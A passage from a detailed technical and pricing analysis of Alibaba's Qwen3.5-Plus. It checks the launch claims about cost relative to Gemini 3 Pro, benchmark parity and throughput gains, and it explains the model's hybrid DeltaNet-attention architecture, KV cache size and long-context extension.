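It is harder to tell whether Alibaba meant memory or price. The evidence for memory is more direct, because CnTechPost and Longport both link the 60% to it. Their reports probably draw on the same Alibaba announcement, so they count for less than two independent ones, but no report links the figure to a particular pair of prices. Comparing the parameter counts also gives a reduction of almost exactly 60%, and unlike a price comparison, it doesn't depend on region or request length.

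The English wording, "cheaper to use", supports reading the 60% as a cut in price. Alibaba could have advertised a much larger price cut, such as the 87% reduction for long international requests, which is some evidence against that reading. But it may have preferred a more cautious number, as it did for throughput. The English claim there was "eight times", although Alibaba also had a figure of 19.

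The 60% most likely began as a figure for memory use and became a general claim about cost in the English version. The price is still roughly 60% lower for customers who moved from Qwen3-Max, though that may be partly a coincidence.

Alibaba could settle the question by naming the predecessor and saying whether "cost" means the customer's bill or its own expenses. If it meant price, it has also not specified the region, request length or mix of input and output. If it meant memory, it has not said how many bytes it used per parameter for each model or whether the total includes the KV cache. It has also not published how much it saves, in dollars or yuan, by running the smaller model.

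## The claim of one-eighteenth of Gemini 3's price

According to Caixin Global, Alibaba said at the launch that Qwen3.5-Plus performed as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and cost about one-eighteenth as much. The price claim is easier to check than the 60% claim, because Alibaba named the model it was comparing against and both companies publish their prices. The ratio is about right for requests of up to 128,000 tokens in mainland China. Outside mainland China, Qwen3.5-Plus cost between a tenth and two-fifths as much as Gemini 3 Pro at launch, depending on the length of the request.

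### How the ratio works out

Google's launch post for developers, *Start building with Gemini 3*, lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists $4 and $18 for longer prompts.

Both pages date from November 2025, but the prices were almost certainly the same when Alibaba made its claim. LLM Gateway's *Gemini 3 Pro (Preview)*, a reseller's page, lists the same two price tiers and says the model went out of service on 26 March 2026. Google released the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later in February. TechInformed reported the same $2 and $12 prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google still listed the same input prices in March.

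The lowest Beijing rates on Alibaba Cloud's launch-day list were $0.115 for input and $0.688 for output, which gives:

input: 0.115 ÷ 2 = 5.75%, or 1/17.4

output: 0.688 ÷ 12 = 5.73%, or 1/17.4

At this length, both companies charged six times as much for output as for input, and both billed reasoning as output. The price ratio between the two models is therefore the same for any mix of question, reasoning and answer, provided both use the same number of tokens. Alibaba quoted only the input price, but this didn't distort the comparison.

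The difference between 17.4 and 18 probably comes from the exchange rate. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, Gemini 3 Pro's input and output prices are 14.4 and 86.4 yuan, exactly 18 times Qwen3.5-Plus's 0.8 and 4.8 yuan. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and any rate from just over 7.0 to 7.4 gives a ratio that rounds to 18, including the 7.34 implied by Alibaba's Singapore prices. Caixin Global converted 0.8 yuan to $0.12, which implies a rate below 7, so "one-seventeenth" would have been slightly more accurate on the day. The discrepancy is about 3%, far smaller than the price differences between regions.

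### The ratio by region and request length

Google's price rises at 200,000 input tokens, which isn't one of Alibaba's thresholds. The table gives the launch price of Qwen3.5-Plus as a percentage of Gemini 3 Pro's.

| Region | Input tokens in the request | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | up to 128K | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 128K to 200K | 14% | 14% |
| Mainland China | 200K to 256K | 7.2% | 9.6% |
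| Mainland China | 256K to 1M | 14% | 19% |
| International and Global | up to 200K | 20% | 20% |
| International and Global | 200K to 256K | 10% | 13% |
| International and Global | 256K to 1M | 30% | 40% |

Only the first row, for requests of up to 128,000 tokens, comes close to one-eighteenth. That limit is roughly 96,000 English words, and most everyday questions are much shorter. Alibaba also advertised the one-million-token window, but the one-eighteenth price did not apply to requests long enough to need most of it. In Beijing, those requests cost between a seventh and a fifth of Google's price, and on the international service they cost 30–40% of it.

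Because the two models' price tiers change at different input lengths, the price ratio can differ sharply between similar requests. In Beijing, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens cost about $0.014 on Qwen3.5-Plus and $0.248 on Gemini 3 Pro, a ratio of about 1/17. With 180,000 input tokens and the same output, the request cost about $0.059 and $0.408 respectively, a ratio of about 1/7.

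Batch processing also narrowed the gap. Google's guide lists it among Gemini 3's features, and Google's price page shows batch rates for its third-generation Pro model at half the standard price. If that discount already applied in February, a short batch job on Gemini 3 Pro would have cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Alibaba listed no batch discount for Qwen3.5-Plus at launch, so the same job would have cost about one-ninth as much on Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing and 40% as much on the international service. Caching makes less difference, because both companies charge 10% of the input price for reused tokens, although Google can add an hourly charge for storing them.

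For an agent that searches the web, tokens may be the smaller part of the bill. LLM Gateway lists searches with Gemini 3 Pro at $0.014 each, and Qianwen charges $0.01 for a search with Qwen. If a task on the international service takes 50,000 input tokens, 4,000 output tokens and five searches, the tokens cost $0.148 on Gemini 3 Pro and $0.030 on Qwen3.5-Plus, the expected one-fifth. With the searches, the totals are $0.218 and $0.080, so Qwen3.5-Plus costs 37% as much. This assumes that Model Studio charges the same search fee as Qianwen and leaves out any free allowance.

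Alibaba's later price cuts brought its prices outside China closer to the claimed one-eighteenth of Gemini 3's. By 1 April, upper-tier prices on the international service had fallen to 12.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's for input and 17% for output. The Global service in Virginia had adopted Beijing's rates, so a customer there could now pay about one-seventeenth of Google's price for a short request. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available by then, but the ratio was the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

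### Who could pay the mainland price

Before those cuts, customers could get the advertised ratio only by using the Beijing region. According to Alibaba Cloud, prices vary by region, and the web addresses and API keys that software uses to reach Model Studio work only in their own region.

Foreign customers could probably use the Beijing region, though not as easily as Singapore. Registering on Alibaba Cloud's Chinese site requires a mainland mobile number. The international site accepts an email address and a number from outside the mainland, but its users must complete real-name registration before buying mainland services, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Who is required to complete real-name registration*.

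For that check, an individual provides a passport or driver's license, and a company provides a business document from its place of registration. The customer must also submit a purchase request. Alibaba Cloud says this gives access to "specific cloud services" in the mainland, which may not include every service. Model Studio is very likely included, because the international site's dollar price list shows the Beijing rates.

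Data location could be a bigger obstacle than the paperwork, because some companies' contracts or local laws would bar them from storing or processing text in mainland China. Distance also adds delay, and Alibaba recommends using a nearby region for faster responses.

The Virginia service is now exempt from the identity check for mainland services, but its computing can still take place in other countries. Alibaba Cloud says it handles prompts and outputs only temporarily where the computing takes place and does not store them there. It makes customers responsible for ensuring that they can legally send data across borders.

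### Whether the two models performed equally well

A price ratio means little if the cheaper model does worse work. Alibaba Cloud's launch post has a table of test scores for the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B that also includes Gemini 3 Pro. These are some of the table's rows.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 88.4 | 91.9 |
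| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| LongBench v2 | Understanding long texts | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 69.0 | 59.2 |

The full table has 79 tests with a score for both models. Qwen3.5 is ahead on 40, Gemini 3 Pro on 38, and they tie on one. This nearly even split supports the word "matches", but it doesn't show that the models have clearly different strengths.

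Gemini 3 Pro leads on 11 of the 12 tests of knowledge, science and reasoning, and on both long-context tests. Qwen3.5 leads on all five web search tests and three of the four coding agent tests. It also wins more of the image and video tests, 23 to 15. Some gaps are large, such as Qwen3.5's 23-point lead on EmbSpatialBench, which tests spatial understanding, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead of almost nine points on Humanity's Last Exam.

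A customer choosing between the two models would learn more from the tests closest to the intended work than from the number of tests each one wins. That count gives a 0.1-point lead the same weight as a 23-point lead, and several of the tests measure nearly the same skill.

Press coverage made the result sound more one-sided than it was. A launch report on LexisNexis says that several benchmarks Alibaba published "only show" Qwen3.5 beating its earlier model and the American ones. That may be true of a short selection in the announcement, but Gemini 3 Pro wins nearly half the comparisons in the full table.

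Alibaba compiled all these scores, and some depend on how it ran the tests. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with an agent that deletes older search results when they take up too much of the context. When the agent discarded everything instead, the same model scored 78.6. That 9.6-point gain is almost as large as Qwen3.5's 9.8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba's notes don't explain how Gemini 3 Pro's context was managed, so the lead could come as much from the surrounding software as from the model. On BabyVision, a test of visual understanding, Qwen3.5 scores 52.3 when it can run code and 43.3 when it can't, compared with 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

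Not all of Alibaba's testing choices favored its own model. On MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, Alibaba used one fixed prompt for Qwen3.5 and gave each competitor the better of two results. It also reported the same Terminal Bench 2 score for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.2, that Google published. Still, Alibaba is comparing a model it sells with a competitor's, and a similar result from a neutral tester would be much stronger evidence of equal performance.

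Any parity with Google's top Pro model was brief. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the same month, and it scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, the usual version of the science test, and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to TechInformed. Google kept the old price, so the price ratio stayed the same while the performance gap grew.

### Google's cheaper models and the Chinese competition

Alibaba compared Qwen3.5-Plus with an expensive model. Google also sold Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model in the same family. UsagePricing's *Gemini 3 Flash Pricing* listed it at $0.50 for input and $3 for output on 15 February, the day before Alibaba's launch. Qwen3.5-Plus was only 20% cheaper than Gemini 3 Flash on the international service, but at the lowest Beijing rate it cost a little under a quarter as much.

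Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* advertises Flash at "less than a quarter the cost of 3 Pro". For short prompts, the price was exactly a quarter. A Gemini 3 Pro customer could therefore cut the price per token by 75% without leaving Google, if Flash was good enough for the job. Google says that Flash beat its older Gemini 2.5 Pro on many benchmarks, but Alibaba's table leaves out Flash, so the launch scores don't show whether Flash or Qwen3.5 was the better model.

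For long requests outside China, Alibaba's model cost more than Gemini 3 Flash. The published Flash price doesn't rise with prompt length, while Alibaba's international service charged $1.20 and $7.20 above 256,000 tokens, 2.4 times as much. A few weeks later, Alibaba cut that tier to $0.50 and $3, the same as Flash. Alibaba may have been matching Google, but both are round numbers, so it could be a coincidence.

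Google had even cheaper models. Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, below even the Beijing price of Qwen3.5-Plus. Flash-Lite was an older, small model for simple work, not a comparable model to Qwen3.5, but its price shows how much Alibaba's price advantage depended on which Google model it picked.

In the three weeks before Alibaba's launch, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, Zhipu AI released GLM-5, MiniMax released M2.5 and ByteDance released its Doubao-Seed-2.0 series. A Chinese buyer would have learned more about the market from a price comparison with these models than from one with Google's.

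Kimi K2.5 is the only one of the four in Alibaba's table of scores. Qwen3.5 beats it on 26 of the 38 text tests with scores for both, often by a wide margin on tasks that involve using tools. Kimi K2.5 is ahead on most of the mathematics tests and on both versions of SWE-bench. Alibaba therefore had a reasonable case that Qwen3.5 outperforms at least one close rival, but the claim that Caixin Global reported compares prices only with Gemini 3 Pro.

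### The ratio in December 2026

Google has replaced most of the models it sold in February. The next table uses current prices from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, except for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose price comes from Google's developer price page in October. The last two columns give Qwen3.5-Plus's input and output prices as percentages of Google's for requests of up to 128,000 tokens, using the same exchange rates as the launch-day comparison.

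| Google model | Price per million tokens | Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing, Virginia or Frankfurt | Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 / $20 | 2.9% / 3.4% | 10% / 12% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | 3.8% / 4.6% | 13% / 16% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | 7.7% / 9.2% | 27% / 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 15% / 18% | 53% / 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | 46% / 46% | 160% / 160% |

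Alibaba could now advertise Qwen3.5-Plus at one thirty-fifth of the input price of Gemini 4 Argon. A Google promotion had halved the prices of Argon and Carbon until 30 November, and during that time the fraction was about one-seventeenth. Argon's price doubled the next day, while Alibaba Cloud's prices did not change.

The larger ratio is less informative than the original, because Alibaba claimed that its model matched Gemini 3 Pro, not Gemini 4. The original comparison still holds for prices. Google's third-generation Pro model was on sale in October at the same $2 and $12, and the ratio of about 1/17 now applies in Virginia and Frankfurt as well as Beijing.

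For a new project, the useful comparison is with the cheapest Google model that does the job well enough. If that is Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus costs about a sixth as much at the Beijing rate and between half and two-thirds as much in Singapore. For requests of more than 256,000 tokens, the Beijing rate rises to 76% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's price for input and 92% for output. Both percentages will halve on 1 January 2027, when Google's introductory price ends and Gemini 3.8 Flash goes up to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output.

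## How the model handles more work on the same hardware

The "eight times" in Alibaba's launch claim most likely comes from a figure of 8.6 for decoding throughput, the rate at which a server generates output tokens for all its users. Alibaba Cloud published four decoding throughput figures at launch.

| Context length | Compared with Qwen3-Max | Compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| 32K | 8.6 times | 3.5 times |
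| 256K | 19.0 times | 7.2 times |

Most of the gain comes from the model's design, which reduces the data that a server has to store and fetch for each user.

### How a server produces a reply

A server first processes all the input tokens together in a stage called prefill. It then generates the reply one token at a time in a stage called decoding. Each new token depends on the ones before it and requires another pass through the model's layers.

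*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, explains that calculation speed mainly limits prefill, while memory bandwidth mainly limits decoding. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its own memory. During prefill, a GPU fetches a weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. When it decodes a reply for a single user, it has to fetch the weight again for each token.

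Operators therefore decode for many users at once. In each pass, the server fetches the weights once and generates one token for every user in the batch.

Requests can't share the work of processing their own text. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. The server stores these in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them, and it reads that user's entire cache for every token it generates. A long request therefore slows down each pass and takes up memory that could have held other users' requests.

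### Sparse experts

Each of the model's 60 layers has 512 experts, according to Qwen's model card. The router selects ten of them for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 128 experts per layer for Qwen3-235B-A22B, with eight used for each token.

The published dimensions imply about 12.6 million parameters per expert. The router chooses from experts that together have about 387 billion parameters, 97% of the model. The ten it selects in each layer contribute about 7.5 billion of the 17 billion active parameters, and the rest are in parts that every token uses. Qwen3.5 needs about 4% of the calculation per token that it would need if all its parameters were active.

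The saving in memory traffic depends on how busy the server is, because different users' tokens need different experts. The next table assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly and that each parameter takes two bytes.

| Users in the batch | Share of routed experts needed | Weights fetched per pass | Weights fetched per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 34 GB | 34 GB |
| 64 | 72% | 570 GB | 9 GB |
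| 256 | 99% | 790 GB | 3 GB |

With 256 users, the server fetches nearly the whole model in every pass, but each user's share is less than a tenth of what the server would fetch for a single user. Sparse experts still reduce calculation at that load, but most of the saving in memory traffic comes from batching. To run large batches, the server needs enough memory for all the users' text.

### A memory that stays the same size

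In 45 of the 60 layers, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced this method, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix of fixed size, called the state. The layer updates the state after each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here Sₜ is the state after token t. The key kₜ works like a label, and the value vₜ is the information to store under it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The layer calculates αₜ and βₜ, both between 0 and 1, from the token.

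The rule is easier to follow as four steps, which the Qwen team sets out in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026):

1. Multiply the whole state by αₜ. A value near 1 keeps the old contents, and a value near 0 clears them.
2. Look up what the state now holds under the new key.
3. Subtract that from the new value to find the difference.
4. Add the fraction βₜ of the difference to the state, under the same key.

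Suppose the state holds a single number, 10, under some key, the new value is 20, αₜ is 0.9 and βₜ is 0.5. The stored 10 fades to 9, which is 11 less than the new value. The layer adds half of that difference, so the state now holds 14.5. Simpler methods add each new value to the old one, so values stored under a repeated key pile up. To produce its output, the layer multiplies the state by a query qₜ, another list of numbers calculated from the current token.

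Each DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 64 of these matrices, each with 128 rows and 128 columns. The matrices in all 45 layers hold 47.2 million numbers, which take up 189 megabytes at 32 bits each. Servers commonly use 32 bits for the state, according to Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) and *KVBuffer* (2026), a paper on serving such models. The state is the same size whether the request has 1,000 tokens or 262,144.

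For short requests, the DeltaNet state takes more memory than ordinary attention would. One DeltaNet layer's state takes as much memory as 2,048 tokens of KV cache in one of the model's attention layers. The server also has to read and rewrite the state for every token it generates. *LeapQuant* (2026) describes a way to compress the state, which sped up decoding by a factor of 1.18 on Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B, another hybrid model, with 512 requests in a batch and 8K of context. Moving the state must therefore have taken a noticeable part of the decoding time.

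### Why some layers still use attention

A fixed-size state can store only so much before its contents interfere with each other. *What Broke & Why* puts the limit at about 128 separate associations per matrix in Qwen3.5. Yang and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model on finding a number hidden in a long text. The model succeeded 92% of the time at 4K tokens but only 30% at 8K.

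Qwen3.5 therefore uses ordinary attention in every fourth layer, which lets it look up any earlier token directly. The Qwen team chose this ratio for Qwen3-Next, the smaller model that introduced the design. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that mixing the two kinds of layer consistently outperformed using either kind alone.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, a later paper from the team, tests the idea by comparing three 25-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text. The DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for a model with attention in every layer and 51.2 for a hybrid whose lower-compute layers could use only the last 128 tokens. The DeltaNet hybrid did worse than the full-attention model on only one benchmark, a coding test. This is good evidence that the lower-compute design doesn't reduce quality at that size, although it comes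 from the company that sells the model.

Hybrid models make it harder to reuse a prompt's prefix. With ordinary attention, a server can reuse the KV cache for any prefix two prompts share, but it can reuse a DeltaNet state only if it saved one at exactly the right point, as *Prefill-as-a-Service* explains. This may be one reason Qwen3.5-Plus supports only explicit caching.

### How much smaller the KV cache is

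Only the 15 attention layers need a KV cache. The published configuration is enough to calculate its size:

bytes per token = attention layers × 2 × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. For Qwen3.5 at 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

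15 × 2 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 30,720 bytes

That is about 30 kilobytes per token, or about 8 gigabytes for a request that fills the model's standard window of 262,144 tokens.

A discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page supports this result. A memory calculator had given 30 kilobytes per token for a cache at 8 bits. A user called YouJiacheng pointed out that the calculator had counted all 60 layers as attention layers and used half the correct head size. With both errors fixed, the figure is 15 kilobytes at 8 bits, and therefore 30 at 16 bits. The calculator's developer accepted the correction.

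For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 94 layers and four key-value heads. Alibaba Cloud gives the older design's head size as 128.

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 94 |
| Layers with ordinary attention | 15 | 94 |
| Key-value heads per attention layer | 2 | 4 |
| Numbers per head | 256 | 128 |
| KV cache per token | 30,720 bytes | 192,512 bytes |
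| KV cache for 32,768 tokens | 1.0 GB | 6.3 GB |
| KV cache for 262,144 tokens | 8.1 GB | 50.5 GB |
| DeltaNet state per request | 0.19 GB | None |

The older model's cache is 6.3 times as large as Qwen3.5's. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers, which accounts for a factor of 1.6, and uses attention in only a quarter of them, which accounts for a factor of four. The heads make no difference, because Qwen3.5 has half as many and each is twice the size.

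A smaller cache lets more users share a server. A machine with eight H200 GPUs has about 320 gigabytes left after loading Qwen3.5 at two bytes per parameter, enough for up to 38 requests of 262,144 tokens each. Qwen3-235B-A22B has fewer parameters and leaves about 660 gigabytes free, but fits only 13 such requests. At 32,768 tokens per request, the limits are about 270 requests for Qwen3.5 and about 100 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Real servers hold fewer because they need working memory and often store extra copies of some data.

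The 15 attention layers still slow the model down on long requests. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) replaces full attention in several hybrid models with a method that reads only part of the cache. This made decoding 1.16 to 1.26 times as fast at 64K tokens and 2.06 to 2.23 times as fast at 256K. Full attention must therefore have taken more than half of the decoding time at 256K.

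The Qwen team itself has since made a similar change in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it described in an August 2026 paper. That model's remaining attention layers also use only selected parts of the text.

### Drafting several tokens at once

Qwen3.5 also has a small module for multi-token prediction, which drafts the next few tokens. The full model then checks all the drafted tokens in one pass. If the module drafts three tokens and only the first two match the full model's predictions, the server keeps those two and replaces the third with the full model's prediction, so one pass produces three tokens instead of one.

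When a server spends most of each pass fetching weights, checking several tokens takes little more time than generating one. The guide to running Qwen's model from vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, includes an Nvidia test on a coding agent's requests. With three tokens drafted for each pass, the server produced an average of 3.2 to 3.3 tokens per pass, out of a possible four.

The gain shrinks as the server gets busier. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) reports tests of the full-size model on Nvidia B200 GPUs, with weights compressed to about four bits each.

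| Requests in the batch | Length of replies | Change in throughput from drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All lengths tested | +100% to +159% |
| 32 or 64 | More than 4,096 tokens | +38% to +90% |
| 64 | 1,024 tokens | Around zero or slightly negative |

A busy server already uses each weight for many users, so it has less spare capacity for checking drafted tokens, and the work on wrong ones is wasted. Drafted tokens also take up space in the KV cache, according to the vLLM guide. In a model with sparse experts, they can also require extra experts.

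Checking fewer drafted tokens can therefore make the model faster. *HybridSpec* (2026) presents a drafting method that leaves almost ten drafted tokens unchecked in each round on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model in the same series. The method produced 5% fewer tokens per round than DFlash, a standard method, but ran at 1.88 times the speed of ordinary decoding, compared with 1.45 times for DFlash. On the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, its speedup was 1.75 times.

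### How far to trust Alibaba's figures

Alibaba Cloud did not disclose the hardware, batch size or numerical precision behind its throughput figures. It also did not say whether multi-token prediction was on or whether both models had to meet the same minimum speed for each user. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, notes that Alibaba has not published a formal technical report for Qwen3.5.

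These omissions matter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, argues that a throughput figure is incomplete without the shape of the workload and the number of simultaneous requests. Software can matter just as much. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* found that throughput for the same model on the same type of AMD GPU rose by up to 19 times in three months as the serving software improved. This increase is unrelated to Alibaba's 19.0 figure, but it shows how much a comparison could depend on how well the software supports each model.

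Between 32K and 256K, Qwen3.5's lead grows by a factor of 2.2 over Qwen3-Max and 2.1 over Qwen3-235B-A22B. This would be expected from its design, because its memory use rises more slowly with the length of the request than theirs does.

The 7.2-fold throughput gain is harder to explain by the smaller cache alone. On very long requests, most of the work in decoding is reading the KV cache, so a cache 6.3 times smaller could raise throughput by at most about 6.3 times. If Alibaba tested both models on the same hardware and at the same precision, something else must have helped. It was most likely multi-token prediction, because Qwen3-235B-A22B doesn't have it.

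Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with Qwen3-Max because Alibaba has never released that model's weights, but they can test Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a paper by researchers from Moonshot and Tsinghua, compares it with Qwen3.5 on the same type of server, with eight H200 GPUs, and measures how quickly each model produces cache data while reading a prompt. With a 32K-token prompt, Qwen3.5 produced about a quarter as much data per second. This supports the claim that Qwen3.5's cache is much smaller, but it doesn't test decoding throughput.

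### What higher throughput does to cost

If the hardware costs the same per hour, 8.6 times the throughput cuts the hardware cost of each output token by 88% (1 − 1/8.6), and 19.0 times the throughput cuts it by 95%. Compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B, the savings are 71% at 32K and 86% at 256K.

The 88% saving is an upper limit because it is possible only if the operator has enough customers to keep the server full. If Qwen3.5 ran at half its capacity and Qwen3-Max at full capacity, the saving would be 77%. The 88% figure also applies only to decoding, and the server has to read each prompt first.

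The next table shows how the total saving over Qwen3-Max depends on prefill. Alibaba has not published a prefill comparison between the two models, so the table includes one case with no improvement and another in which Qwen3.5 processes prompts twice as fast.

| Decoding's share of Qwen3-Max's hardware cost | Saving if prefill is no faster | Saving if prefill is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85% |
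| 50% | 44% | 69% |
| 20% | 18% | 58% |

A short question that needs a long chain of reasoning belongs near the top of the table, and a request to summarize a long document in a few sentences belongs near the bottom. For that kind of summary, prefill speed matters more than the 8.6 figure.

### Why reading prompts may improve less

During prefill, the server uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, so reducing memory traffic helps less. The number of calculations matters more, and Qwen3.5's 17 billion active parameters are only 23% fewer than Qwen3-235B-A22B's 22 billion. DeltaNet layers save calculation on long prompts. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work, while the work in a DeltaNet layer only doubles.

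*Prefill-as-a-Service* reports the measured rate at which each model produced cache data. Dividing the size of the cache by that rate gives the prefill time, so the gain can be estimated. The estimates below assume a 16-bit cache for both models. The ranges for Qwen3.5 depend on whether the researchers counted the DeltaNet state as cache data.

| Prompt length | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5's speed in comparison |
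|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 0.6 seconds | 0.3–0.6 seconds | 1.0–1.8 times |
| 32K | 1.5 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds | 1.3–1.6 times |
| 128K | 9.4 seconds | 4.3–4.5 seconds | 2.1–2.2 times |

At 32K, the gain is less than half the 3.5 times that Alibaba claims for decoding. The test used an early version of SGLang, another open-source serving program, and later versions may do better.

Smaller models show a similar pattern. *dQwen3.5* (2026) measured how fast models based on Qwen3.5 process a whole sequence in one pass, which is similar to prefill. A hybrid with about two billion parameters was slower than a comparable full-attention model on short sequences and faster on long ones. A nine-billion-parameter hybrid was also slower on short sequences but approached the speed of full-attention models as the sequences got longer.

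Alibaba Cloud has reported much larger prefill gains for Qwen3-Next, which shares Qwen3.5's design. It says Qwen3-Next processes prompts nearly seven times as fast as Qwen3-32B at 4K tokens and more than ten times as fast beyond 32K. But Qwen3-Next has only three billion active parameters, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its roughly 32 billion for every token. Much of the gain must come from that difference, which is far smaller between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

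### Why users may not get faster replies

Throughput counts tokens for all of a server's users together, so it can rise while each user's reply gets slower. SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off for Qwen3.5 in February 2026 on a server with eight AMD MI355X GPUs. Each request had 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, and the throughput figures include both.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per GPU | Output tokens per second for each user |
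|---|---|---|
| 4 | 172 | 41 |
| 16 | 568 | 35 |
| 64 | 1,288 | 19 |

Increasing simultaneous requests from four to 64 multiplied throughput by 7.5, just under the "eight times" in Alibaba's claim. The time to write 1,000 tokens also rose, from about 24 seconds to 52.

An operator can use a more efficient model to serve more people at the same speed, to give the same number of people faster replies, or to do some of both. For high throughput on H200 GPUs, the vLLM guide recommends distributing users and experts across the GPUs. For fast replies, it recommends having all eight GPUs work together on each token and turning on multi-token prediction.

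Better software can improve both throughput and the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on MI355X* reports that by August 2026, the best combination of software and numerical precision could process 6,209 tokens per second per GPU while delivering 50 tokens per second to each user. Throughput was nearly five times the highest in the February test, and each user got more tokens per second than any user in that test.

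Qwen3.5 can be very fast when a server has few users. In tests that PyTorch reports, a single user got up to about 580 tokens per second on eight B200 GPUs. Speed fell only slightly on longer requests, from about 530 tokens per second at 128K to 495 at 256K.

That stability depends on the software that runs the 15 attention layers. In one test in the vLLM guide, a single MI355X generated 119 tokens per second after a prompt of about 200 tokens and 117 after one of about 30,000. With the attention software that vLLM selects automatically on that GPU, the speed dropped from 116 to 19.

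## What the one-million-token window offers and costs

The one-million-token window of Qwen3.5-Plus is almost four times as long as the 262,144 tokens the downloadable model can handle without special settings. According to Qwen's model card, extra configuration raises the downloadable model's limit to 1,010,000 tokens.

The window has to hold both input and output, which is why Alibaba Cloud caps the input at 983,616 tokens with thinking on and 991,808 with it off. With thinking on, the longest input leaves only 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. A customer who wants room for the full reasoning and answer allowances has to keep the input below about 852,500 tokens.

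Alibaba Cloud also limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute. The limit is five million under the plain name "qwen3.5-plus", enough for five requests that nearly fill the window, and one million under either dated name, enough for one such request.

### Who gained a longer window

The older Qwen-Plus already offered a one-million-token window. Alibaba Cloud's launch-day price list gives it a slightly higher input limit than Qwen3.5-Plus, 995,904 tokens with thinking on. Qwen3.5-Plus may still fit more text into its window because it has a larger vocabulary.

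Qwen-Flash, Qwen-Coder and a November 2024 version of Qwen-Turbo also had one-million-token windows. Qwen-Long, available only in mainland China, had a ten-million-token window and cost $0.072 per million input tokens, about an eighth of the Qwen3.5-Plus price for very long requests.

Qwen3-Max had a window of 262,144 tokens. Its customers could now send much longer requests to Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba considers equally good at text.

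### How YaRN extends the window

The model card recommends YaRN, a method that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) introduced in *YaRN* for models that use rotary position embedding. Rotary position embedding gives attention layers information about how far apart two tokens are. It rotates pairs of numbers in each token's query and key, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that grows with the token's position. The difference between two tokens' angles therefore depends on the distance between them.

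Each pair rotates at its own speed. The number of tokens that pair d needs for a full turn is:

λ = 2π × b^(2d/D)

For Qwen3.5, b is 10,000,000 and D, the count of rotated numbers in each head, is 64, which makes 32 pairs, numbered from 0 to 31. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest would need 38 million tokens to complete one.

The slow pairs are the problem. Within 262,144 tokens they cover only part of a circle, so a longer text rotates them to angles the model did not meet at its native length. YaRN deals with this in five steps:

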